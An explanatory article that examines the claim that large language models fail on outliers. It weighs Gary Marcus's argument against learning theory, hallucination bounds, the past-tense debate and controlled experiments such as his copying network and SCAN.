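# Do large language models fail on outliers, and does that mean artificial general intelligence is far off?

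## The claim that language models fail on outliers, and the argument built on it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Some researchers hold that LLMs, like earlier programs that learned from examples, work well on inputs that resemble their training examples and badly on outliers, meaning inputs that do not. These researchers often conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do or learn whatever a capable human can, cannot be close, because it would have to cope with the unfamiliar.

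Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for some thirty years, makes the argument most bluntly in his essay *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, published on 1 August 2024. He writes that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers". He thinks anyone who grasps this will see the forecasts of imminent AGI from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil as fantasy, like expecting very tall ladders to reach the moon. His reason is that "as yet we have no general solution to the outlier problem."

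Marcus also predicts in the essay that the generative AI industry will collapse. That prediction is separate from his claim about outliers, because investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving, and share prices are poor evidence of how a model handles unusual inputs.

### How training works

Developers first cut a large amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and the token that actually comes next is the right answer. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its error (the loss) is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight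 slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After training on trillions of tokens, the model continues text very well. Marcus (2024) calls it "autocomplete on steroids" in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, an essay published four days before the one on outliers.

The phrase describes that first stage better than the training that now follows it. Developers then train the model on examples of well-followed instructions and on human judgements of its answers. Since about 2024 they have also relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Much of the skill of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, comes from this stage. RLVR rewards a correct answer whether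 or not the text leading to it resembles anything a person has written.

The training distribution is the range of examples a model learned from, together with how often each kind occurs. The frequencies matter because training lowers the model's average loss. If f is the share of the data that belongs to some kind of text, and L is the model's loss on that kind, the average loss is the sum of f × L over all the kinds. When a kind has a share of one in a million, the model can do very badly on it with almost no effect on the average. A kind with a share of zero has no effect, so the model's performance on it is a by-product of what it learned from other kinds. The dispute between the two sides is over how good that performance can be.

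Discussions of outliers often use two other terms, distribution shift and the long tail. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system saw in training and the cases it meets in use, such as when a spam filter trained on last year's mail meets new kinds of spam. Marcus treats it as the current name for his outlier problem. The long tail is the large number of kinds of case that are individually rare but common when taken together. If 50,000 kinds of situation each occur once in a million occasions, then one occasion in twenty involves one of them. The first reader to comment under Marcus's essay preferred "long tail" because "outliers" suggests that there are not many. A long-tail case may well appear in the training data a few times, in which case more data helps, whereas the new cases after a shift may not appear there at all.

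### Four meanings of "outlier"

Marcus uses one word for several things, and a good deal of the confusion in this debate comes from that.

An input can be an outlier because it is rare. For example, a user might ask for the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist whom two web pages mention. The question is ordinary, but the answer appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to retain it. Reasoning will not supply the fact, though a web search might.

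An outlier can also be a familiar problem with a detail changed. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car accident that injures his son, and a doctor at the hospital cannot operate "because he's my son". The answer is that the doctor is the boy's mother. Marcus recounts that Colin Fraser, a machine-learning specialist who collects such failures, wrote a version in which the mother is dead, and ChatGPT still answered with "the man's other parent—his mother". Marcus's explanation is that the wording was similar enough to the original riddle to trigger its answer. Altered word problems like this one are the first example he gives in the outlier essay.

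Other inputs are new in structure, with familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination or length. Multiplication is the standard example. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers and 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit ones, so no training set can contain more than a small fraction of the longer problems. The schoolbook method is the same for both, but in the studies Marcus drew on in 2024, LLMs were markedly better at the shorter problems. A pocket calculator shows no such drop, because it runs the same steps on any digits that fit.

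Lastly, a task can be new in kind. An example is a newly invented game that comes without rules, so the player has to discover the goal by trying moves. The player may have no stored method to adapt. The line between "new in structure" and "new in kind" is a matter of judgement, and people on opposite sides of the debate tend to draw it in different places.

A model's success or failure on one sort of outlier is weak evidence of how it will do on the others. It could get the botanist wrong and still prove a theorem nobody had proved before. Some of Marcus's own cases also fit more than one category. For example, the overturned truck that confused a driverless car in his essay was a familiar object in a rare position.

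### The past-tense debate

Marcus traces his argument to a debate in the 1980s and 1990s about English verbs. Most verbs are regular and take -ed in the past tense (walk, walked), but about 180 are irregular (sing, sang). Young children say things like "holded", which they have presumably never heard from an adult. For a long time, the natural explanation was that they had learned the -ed rule and were applying it too widely.

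In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland reported in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a neural network they had built with no such rule could learn both sorts of verb. It coded the sound of each verb as a pattern over 460 features, each describing three neighbouring sounds, and coded the past tense over another 460, which makes 211,600 connections between the two. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (2012), report that the network was trained on 420 verbs over 84,000 iterations and ended with good results on almost all of them. Because verbs that sound alike share features, what the network learned about one carried over to the others. After learning fling–flung and cling–clung, a network like this will tend to turn the invented verb "spling" into "splung", which it could not do by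 memorising alone. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) stress that the network could form past tenses for verbs it had not been trained on, all by one "uniform procedure".

The network had trouble with verbs that sounded like nothing in its training set. For some of these it produced strange blends ("membled" for the past tense of "mail") or no answer. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the network at length in 1988, though they granted that it handled many verbs and even reproduced some of children's errors. Prasada and Pinker (1993) then compared people with the network on invented verbs. Once the experimenters had allowed for how odd the stem itself was, people were about as willing to add -ed to the peculiar "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip", whereas the network's answers depended on how closely a verb resembled those in its training set.

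Pinker gave the example "In grim notoriety, Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Nobody has heard the verb before, and it sounds like no other, yet any English speaker can form its past tense, because the rule applies to any verb. Pinker, Prince and Marcus concluded that the mind uses two systems for the past tense, a memory that works by similarity for irregular verbs and a rule for everything else. On this account, the brain is what Marcus now calls "a neurosymbolic hybrid", part neural network and part explicit symbols and rules. Ever since, he has favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines the two in software, as the remedy.

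McClelland and Patterson, on the other side of the debate, replied in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002) that a true rule should apply uniformly, and that people do not use -ed uniformly. More than 300 English verbs end in sounds like those of "rush" and "laugh", and all of them are regular; when people judge invented verbs with such endings, they rate the -ed form higher than usual. Meaning also affects which form people choose. When the invented verb "frink" appears in a sentence about drinking, people tend to say "frank", but they are more likely to say "frinked" when the sentence suggests blinking. McClelland and Patterson also objected to the ploamph experiment's allowance for odd stems, which they thought may have subtracted a real effect. I find it hard to see why a pure rule would produce these patterns, though a rule competing with a similarity-based memory might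 produce some of them.

Later networks did much better as engineering, which is a separate matter from whether they explain human psychology. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained a modern network on the same task without building in any knowledge of speech sounds, and concluded that its design and performance "invalidate many of the criticisms" of 1988. Pinker had also claimed less than is often thought. In a letter written after the critique, *answers to S. Harnad's questions, longer version*, he denied ever having claimed that such networks "cannot learn the past tense rule, or anything else, in principle". His concern was which theory of human psychology is true. The general claim that networks fail on cases far enough outside the space of their training examples is Marcus's own. It dates from a 1998 article and rests on experiments with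 small three-layer networks.

The old debate therefore supports the 2024 essay less than Marcus suggests. It established that one small network generalised by resemblance and that people can go further. It doesn't settle whether much larger networks, trained on far more data, must have the same limit, and current LLMs can certainly handle an invented verb.

### The argument in four premises

Marcus leaves some of the steps from outliers to AGI unstated. Written out, they are:

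1. Systems that learn by fitting examples fail on cases far enough from those examples.
2. LLMs are systems of that type.
3. AGI would have to handle such cases.
4. No general remedy exists, and none is imminent.

Therefore AGI is not near.

Learning theory is relevant to premise 1, as are experiments in which researchers build the training data themselves and so know exactly what lies outside it. The phrase "far enough" in the premise needs a measure of distance agreed on in advance. Without one, a defender of the premise can say that every success was near the training data and every failure was far from it, so no result could count against the premise.

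Premise 2 is nearly a truism for the first stage of training. Marcus compares an LLM to a times table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 14, but he concedes that real models "generalize to a modest degree". Only tests on finished models can settle how far they generalize, using altered problems, questions about rare facts, and puzzles written after training ended. Such tests bear on premises 1 and 2 together, since they show whether actual LLMs have the predicted weakness.

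The argument also depends on what counts as the system. Developers now wrap a model in a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and ways to act, and some of those tools are symbolic in Marcus's sense. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls this "truly, genuinely amazing" and attributes much of it to Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. If he is right, a neural network joined to a symbolic checker helped produce the proof, and an argument about LLMs alone is little evidence of how far such combinations can go.

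### How much novelty general intelligence demands

Premise 3 depends on the definition of AGI, and the definitions in use differ quite a lot in how much novelty a system must handle. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is routine, so a system could meet this definition while failing at new kinds of tasks, as long as it handled the rare and altered cases that come up in an ordinary working week.

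In 2022, Marcus defined artificial general intelligence as flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability that match or exceed a human's. Reliability is the demanding part, because a system that usually handles odd cases still falls short if its errors are worse or more frequent than a person's. The computer scientist François Chollet puts the most weight on novelty. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. On that view, even impressive skill at familiar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence, and a newly invented game is close to the ideal test.

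In practice, people switch between these standards. Marcus argues that the Riemann proof is not a sign that AGI has arrived, because Alpöge had to guide the process. But hardly any human could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, even with guidance, so requiring an unguided proof would disqualify nearly everyone from general intelligence. His stronger point is that success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine or business, which have no counterpart to Lean and mathlib and where nobody can check an answer so cleanly.

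### Who accepts the argument and who rejects it

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute holds a milder version. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a test from early 2024 by Mitchell and Martha Lewis. If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? People and LLMs both say ijkm. Lewis and Mitchell then posed such problems in made-up alphabets, such as one with b and u swapped, so that the letter after t is b. People still did well, and the GPT models of the day did worse. Mitchell considers doing the right thing in a new situation the core of understanding. She accepts that machines may become able to do this, though probably not through LLMs. Her later essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, uses its title phrase to describe how uneven AI's abilities are, which is easier to defend than the unqualified claim that it fails.

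Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City in London, proposes the same remedy as Marcus. He argues in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that reliability will come from joining neural networks to symbolic knowledge, not from ever more computing power. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling has little patience with the dispute and told Scientific American, "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

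Those who reject the argument mostly attack premise 4 by pointing to the progress models have already made. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that Marcus had listed things GPT models got wrong and that later models got most of them right. Scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computation, seemed to be removing the flaws without any new principle. Benjamin Todd made a sharper complaint in the title of a 2025 post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. A commenter there imagined a future in which AI has solved all but one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and Marcus still insists that deep learning has hit a wall.

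In reply to Alexander, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct response to any given example had gone up, but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. In December 2024 he told the journalist Casey Newton the same thing, arguing that improving on a specific example is not the same as repairing "a general class of errors", and that the published examples were presumably in the training data by then (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). Two months later, in Fortune (2025), he argued that pure scaling was running out, and cited the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". At the end of 2025 he told Axios, in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, that LLMs are not the real thing.

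By October 2026 Marcus was less categorical, at least for a moment. After OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results from an unreleased model, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or could be a clever use of Lean with no generality outside mathematics. OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. His view was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 4, because he can't assert that no remedy is imminent if he can't rule out that one has just appeared.

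Fresh problems can at least test whether developers have reduced a class of errors or only fixed individual examples. If they have only patched the published cases, new models should fail on fresh problems of the same type about as often as old models did. If the weakness itself has shrunk, new models should fail less often. Collections of amusing failures cannot settle this, because they leave out how many attempts it took to find each failure. Marcus wrote in 2024 that it is "always possible to come up with new variations" that a given system will get wrong. That may be true, but it is also true of people, and his argument depends on how often the systems fail.

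## What learning theory says about cases unlike the examples

Theorists have proved several results related to Marcus's first premise, that systems which learn by fitting examples fail on cases far enough from those examples. All of these results are narrower than the premise, and some of the firmest concern facts that are merely rare rather than very different from the examples.

### The standard guarantee

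The basic guarantee of learning theory assumes that the training examples and the new cases come independently from one distribution, D. Suppose a learner picks its rule from a finite list of candidates, H, after seeing n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on new cases lies within

√[(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

of its error rate on the examples. If a rule has to fit into 100 bits of code, the list has at most 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and 10,000 examples put the two error rates within about 6 percentage points of each other, with 95% confidence. A million examples bring that down to 0.6 points. The proof is short: any one rule has only a tiny chance of looking much better on 10,000 random examples than it really is, and the chance stays small even when added up over all 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

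An LLM has billions of weights, so the list of candidates is far too long for this version to be useful. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that the classical results fail to explain why deep learning works, and that theorists have moved to bounds that depend on the training method or the particular solution it found. These bounds usually still assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

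The guarantee weakens when the inputs a model meets in use come from a different distribution than its training data. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in training, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most c. For example, if c is 10, a model that errs on 1% of cases like its training data will err on at most 10% of cases in use. But if some inputs in use never occur in the training distribution D, no value of c is large enough, and the theory puts no limit on the error rate for those inputs.

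Like the training loss, the guarantee concerns an average, so rare cases can cause trouble even when the distribution never shifts.

### Rare cases and arbitrary facts

Textbooks used to warn against fitting a model too closely to odd examples, which might be mistakes. However, neural networks often reach 95–100% accuracy on their training labels, including the wrong ones, while scoring much lower on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this is close to the best a learner can do.

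His account treats each category as a mixture of many small groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background, and most of the resulting groups are rare. A set of n examples will contain just one member of some groups. If such a group accounts for about one case in n, memorising its single example helps, since more of its members will turn up later. If the group is far rarer than that, memorising the example gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from one example how rare its group is, so it does best to memorise all such examples, because ignoring them would lose the useful ones.

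Feldman gives a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common categories.

Some evidence suggests that real data behave this way. In a follow-up with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman removed memorised examples from image collections, and accuracy on new images dropped. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports support from language tests too, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also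 help a model with new combinations. If Feldman is right, memorising rare examples is not evidence that a model has failed to learn. But when a group has no examples, even his ideal learner can only guess from its prior assumptions.

Birthdays are the extreme case, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a base model's rate of false statements about such arbitrary facts is close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors. A base model is one that has been through only the first stage of training.

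An estimator due to Alan Turing links the two. If we hide each statement in a large set of statements about birthdays in turn, the person it concerns will be missing from the rest exactly when the set mentions that person once. Hiding a statement imitates meeting a new one, so the share of statements about people mentioned only once estimates the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new.

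*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training data in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. A base model should then get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If eight out of ten statements give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different obscure person's, the share is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once.

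Why can't the model just stick to the birthdays it knows? Training rewards it for matching the text, and the text answers questions about obscure people with dates. Asked about somebody new, a base model therefore tends to produce a date, with one chance in 365 of being right. In the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, s is the share of training examples whose question appears once (leaving out answers of "I don't know"), E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

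error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The δ term measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model gives answers that it rates above a certain probability and how often the training text gives those answers. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. With s = 0.2, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term exceeds 0.9, so the bound is negative and uninformative.

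The theorem is therefore informative only under certain conditions. *Innovation* (2026) points out a related weakness in the 2023 version, which can become vacuous for a large enough corpus unless one adds an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts. The model could still make things up in that case, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) studied empirically how often a model invents facts, and they treat the seen-once rate and miscalibration as the two main influences.

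A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated to its training text. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, are "inevitable only for base models". Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" to the fifth of the birthday questions it had answered wrongly. The model would know no more birthdays than before, but a user could look up the missing ones.

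"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' continued guessing to the way tests are usually marked. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing a person's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, and a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −9.

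The birthday errors arise on questions from the same distribution the model trained on. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of error. Their example is a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be unlikely in the training data and which some models may get wrong. More examples of birthdays would not help with that question, and abstaining would help only if the model detected that the question was unlike its training data.

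### Why every learner needs a bias

Reizinger and colleagues used a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current LLMs, to show that the loss does not determine what a model does with inputs that never occur in training. They trained it on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings like "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training, to test whether it would still make the counts match.

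It did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with roughly zero before training. They also trained two other versions with extra material, one designed to encourage the matching and one to discourage it. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the strange openings.

The loss had not rewarded the first network for matching the counts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the behaviour to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They also proved that the loss can leave a model's behaviour similarly undetermined on inputs that are very improbable but not impossible. Two models can have almost identical losses even though only one can learn a task from examples in its prompt.

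Some bias is unavoidable. Suppose a learner has to label each of the eight possible three-digit binary inputs yes or no, and has seen the labels of five. The other three can be labelled in eight ways, all consistent with what the learner saw. Whatever it predicts, it will get 1.5 of the three right on average over those eight possibilities. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this reasoning to learning in general. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), they imply that no single algorithm can solve all problems well without strong assumptions.

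The theorems apply to people and to symbolic programs as much as to neural networks, so they can't show that networks are the worse learners. They also average over every conceivable problem, and nearly all conceivable problems are noise. One measure of the structure in a string of digits is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Because there are few short programs, fewer than one binary string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the problems people care about, by contrast, share a good deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it well.

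With strong assumptions about the function being learned, a guarantee can extend beyond the region the examples came from. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves such results for certain smooth functions of very many variables. With one variable, requiring stable predictions outside the sampled region slows the rate at which error shrinks from exponential to a power law. With infinitely many variables, the error already shrinks by a power law inside the region, and predicting outside it may only reduce the exponent. One of the main results requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable, and nobody knows this for the whole of written language.

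### Marcus's copying network

The most precise version of the outlier argument is about a mismatch between the biases of neural networks and those of people. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) starts from the point that every learner has biases. Given the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8, most people would say that 7 becomes 7. But a rule that leaves even numbers alone and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the pairs just as well, and gives 6. A network meant to model the human mind ought to prefer the answers people prefer.

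Marcus tested this with a network of ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. Each input and output unit stood for one digit of a binary number, and the task was to copy the number. When he trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned to copy every one. He then trained it on the even numbers alone, whose last binary digit is always 0. Given ten 1s, this network produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, the number of hidden units or the number of hidden layers made no difference.

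The equations of training explain why. After each example, the weight on the connection from a unit a to an output unit changes by

learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × activity of a

With a learning rate of 0.1, a target of 0, an output of 0.6 and an activity of 0.8, the weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, a decrease of about 0.012. If the activity is 0 instead, the product is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The same rule applies to the weights leading out of an input unit. The last input digit was 0 in every even number, so the weights leading out of its unit stayed at their random starting values.

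The last output unit's target was always 0, so each training step adjusted its incoming weights slightly to keep it off, until it stayed off whatever the other digits were. When an odd number arrived, the last input unit came on for the first time and sent its signal through untrained weights to an output unit that had learned to stay at 0.

Learning to copy the other nine digits did not help the network copy the tenth, because the formula for the weights into one output unit does not include the targets of the other outputs. Marcus compares such a network to a set of separate classifiers. All ten outputs share the hidden units, but the weights from those units to the tenth output still had to be learned from that output's own targets, which were the same in every training example.

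He calls the network's answer "a perfectly reasonable induction", because the last digit of the answer was never 1 in the training data. Marcus (2003) later made the same point with four digits. Answering 1110 to the input 1111 would fit the data perfectly, but few people would give that answer.

Further experiments ruled out some easy fixes. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, so that it was well trained on the last one, and then taught it to reverse numbers using only even numbers. It failed to reverse odd ones. Another type of network, which read one word at a time, was trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it did not produce "blicket". He argued that training on 999 words would not have helped it with the thousandth. People, by contrast, need only see WXH become HXW and HKX become XKH to know that SOC becomes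 COS.

### What later networks changed

Current LLMs easily complete the sentence about the blicket. They learn by gradient descent, which still never changes a weight whose input is always zero. But the copying failure also depended on two conditions that no longer hold.

One was that each digit had its own weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so what it learns about copying a word in one place is available in another. Its attention mechanism, which lets each position draw information from earlier ones, also uses the same weights for every word. The other was that each item had its own unit and shared nothing with the other items. An LLM represents a token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, hardly any of them exactly zero, and related tokens have similar lists. An invented word is split into tokens the model has seen many times.

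Marcus anticipated both workarounds. He agreed that a network with a single copying unit that slides along the number one digit at a time would copy anything, but thought it would succeed because it carried out a symbolic program of taking each digit in turn and copying it. He was less hopeful about representing each item with many shared units, because new items might still contain untrained features and blends of items could be ambiguous. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. Representing Arthur and Victoria together then activates the same four units as representing Penny and Mike. LLMs avoid this ambiguity at the output, where every token has its own probability, so two plausible next words can both score highly.

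The first worry still applies in some cases. A token that is in the model's vocabulary but never appeared in the training text would raise much the same problem as the tenth digit. If the model learns a separate set of numbers for each position, a position beyond the end of the longest training text would too.

In his 2024 essay, Marcus blames the "localism" of neural network training for an inherent problem with outliers, both in 1998 and now. Training is still local in his sense, but the 1998 paper demonstrated the effect of local training on networks that shared nothing between digits, and LLMs do share. Marcus could instead say that transformers have acquired some of the symbolic machinery he thought necessary. The 1998 argument would then still hold, but it would no longer count against LLMs.

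The 1998 result also doesn't predict that LLMs will fail on the altered surgeon riddle, though that failure may well be a real weakness. Marcus defined the "training space" by features. An input lies inside it if each of its features appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any feature is new. The altered riddle consists entirely of familiar words, so by that definition it lies inside. Marcus claimed only that networks sometimes generalise to such inputs and sometimes do not, depending on the details. He did add that an item can be familiar and still be new to a particular function, as the reversal experiment showed. But an LLM learns one enormous function, from text to the next token, and it isn't obvious how to divide that into parts and say which items are new to which part.

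### What counts as outside the examples

The popular claim that neural networks can interpolate but not extrapolate is useless under the standard geometrical definition of those words, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) found in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. Under that definition, interpolation means predicting for a point inside the convex hull of the training examples, and extrapolation means predicting for a point outside it. If the examples were nails in a board, their convex hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

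Most new points land inside the region the examples span when each example has two measurements, but almost none do when each has hundreds. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed to keep new points inside that region grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d. That is about 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁷ at 200. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that nearly all of the volume in high dimensions lies close to the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume.

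An image has thousands of dimensions, so a working image classifier extrapolates in this sense on almost every new image, even when the image comes from the same distribution as the training set. The standard guarantee covers that case.

"Outside" could instead be measured in the model's own representation, the lists of numbers it computes internally, where inputs that are alike in ways that matter for the task should be close together. This is surely better than comparing pixels, which are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same animal. But the convex hull is still a poor boundary, even in this representation. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal representation of a trained image network, which has 512 dimensions, and looked at small random selections of them. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull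 of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. They conclude that the field needs better geometrical definitions that track how well a model performs.

How far a case lies from the training data may be more useful to know than whether it falls outside a sharp boundary. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the convex hull of the training images, but none lay very far outside. Measuring Marcus's "far enough" this way would require specifying a representation as well as a distance.

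The high-dimensional argument weakens Marcus's claim less than it weakens the slogan, because he didn't define the training space as a convex hull. In a footnote, he considers a network trained on 101 and 011, and counts 111 as inside the training space because each of its digits has appeared in the same position before, even though 111 is outside the convex hull of the two examples. The odd numbers in his copying experiment were outside the training space by either definition.

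### What a transformer can compute, and what training finds

Some defenders of LLMs appeal to a different branch of theory, about what a network could compute given the right weights or prompt. The results are discouraging for a transformer that has to answer at once. According to an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place such a model within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Theorists believe many problems with quick step-by-step solutions fall outside that class.

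Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. The text so far can serve as memory, with each new token recording one more step of a calculation. A transformer with no cap on the number of steps it can write can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and can therefore run any algorithm.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, showed this for one of Meta's Llama 4 models, which anyone can download. They used a simple system of 1,857 rules, each of which replaces a pair of symbols with one or two new ones. An automated trial-and-error search found a prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly. The system is known to be able to carry out any computation, so the model can run any program by chaining these steps together, if it has unlimited room to write. The researchers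 conclude that the failures critics report "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations of language models", and put them down to a failure to find the right prompt.

A prompt exists for any computable task partly because the prompt can contain the whole program, in which case whoever wrote or found the program did the generalising. In the same paper, Lewandowski and colleagues also took untrained networks with random weights and trained a separate pair of networks to translate symbols into and out of them. Above a certain size, the untrained networks could apply the 1,857 rules too. An untrained network can therefore be a universal computer, so universality is not a sign that a network has learned to deal with unfamiliar cases.

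The results rule out the strong sceptical claim that LLMs are the wrong kind of machine to follow a general procedure at all. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong essay that takes doubts about LLM reasoning seriously, says the results don't show that training on next-token prediction produces general reasoning, only that nobody can dismiss it as impossible. Marcus made the same distinction in 1998, when enthusiasts cited proofs that some neural network can approximate almost any function. He wrote that such proofs concern "what networks can represent, not what they can learn."

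## Experiments in which the training data is known

Learning theory can't predict which of the many solutions that fit the data a network will learn, so researchers have to train networks and test them. Commercial LLMs are poor subjects for this because their developers rarely publish the training data, and even someone with access could hardly search trillions of tokens for everything similar to a test question. When one of these models solves a puzzle, the answer may have been in its training data, and when it fails, nobody can tell how much the puzzle differed from that data.

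Researchers who generate the training data themselves, usually with a program, know which test cases are new. They can also identify the cause of failures by changing one feature of the data, training the network again and seeing whether the failures change. Marcus could attribute his copying network's failure to the lack of odd numbers in its training data because the same network succeeded when he included them.

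The drawback of these experiments is that most of the networks are small and trained on only one artificial task. The written record contains many examples of people following instructions and reusing methods. A model trained on much of that record may have learned habits from those examples that a network trained on letter puzzles could not have learned.

### New combinations of familiar words

The best-known experiment of this type uses SCAN, a small language of navigation commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command such as "jump twice and run" and must produce the actions JUMP JUMP RUN. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for language.

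The networks got almost everything right when the commands were divided at random between training and testing. They did very badly when the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, or when they had learned a verb only in isolation and then had to use it in longer commands. A later review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), gives average accuracies of 100% on a random division and 12.5% on one that required systematic rules.

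*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and a colleague, links the failure to how the networks represent a new verb. If "dax" is new, the network has not learned to represent it like "run" or "look", so nothing it learned about those verbs carries over. Marcus's tenth digit posed a similar problem. The follow-up also tested new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right", where the networks had already seen each word in many other commands. The networks showed more ability here than in the original tests, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

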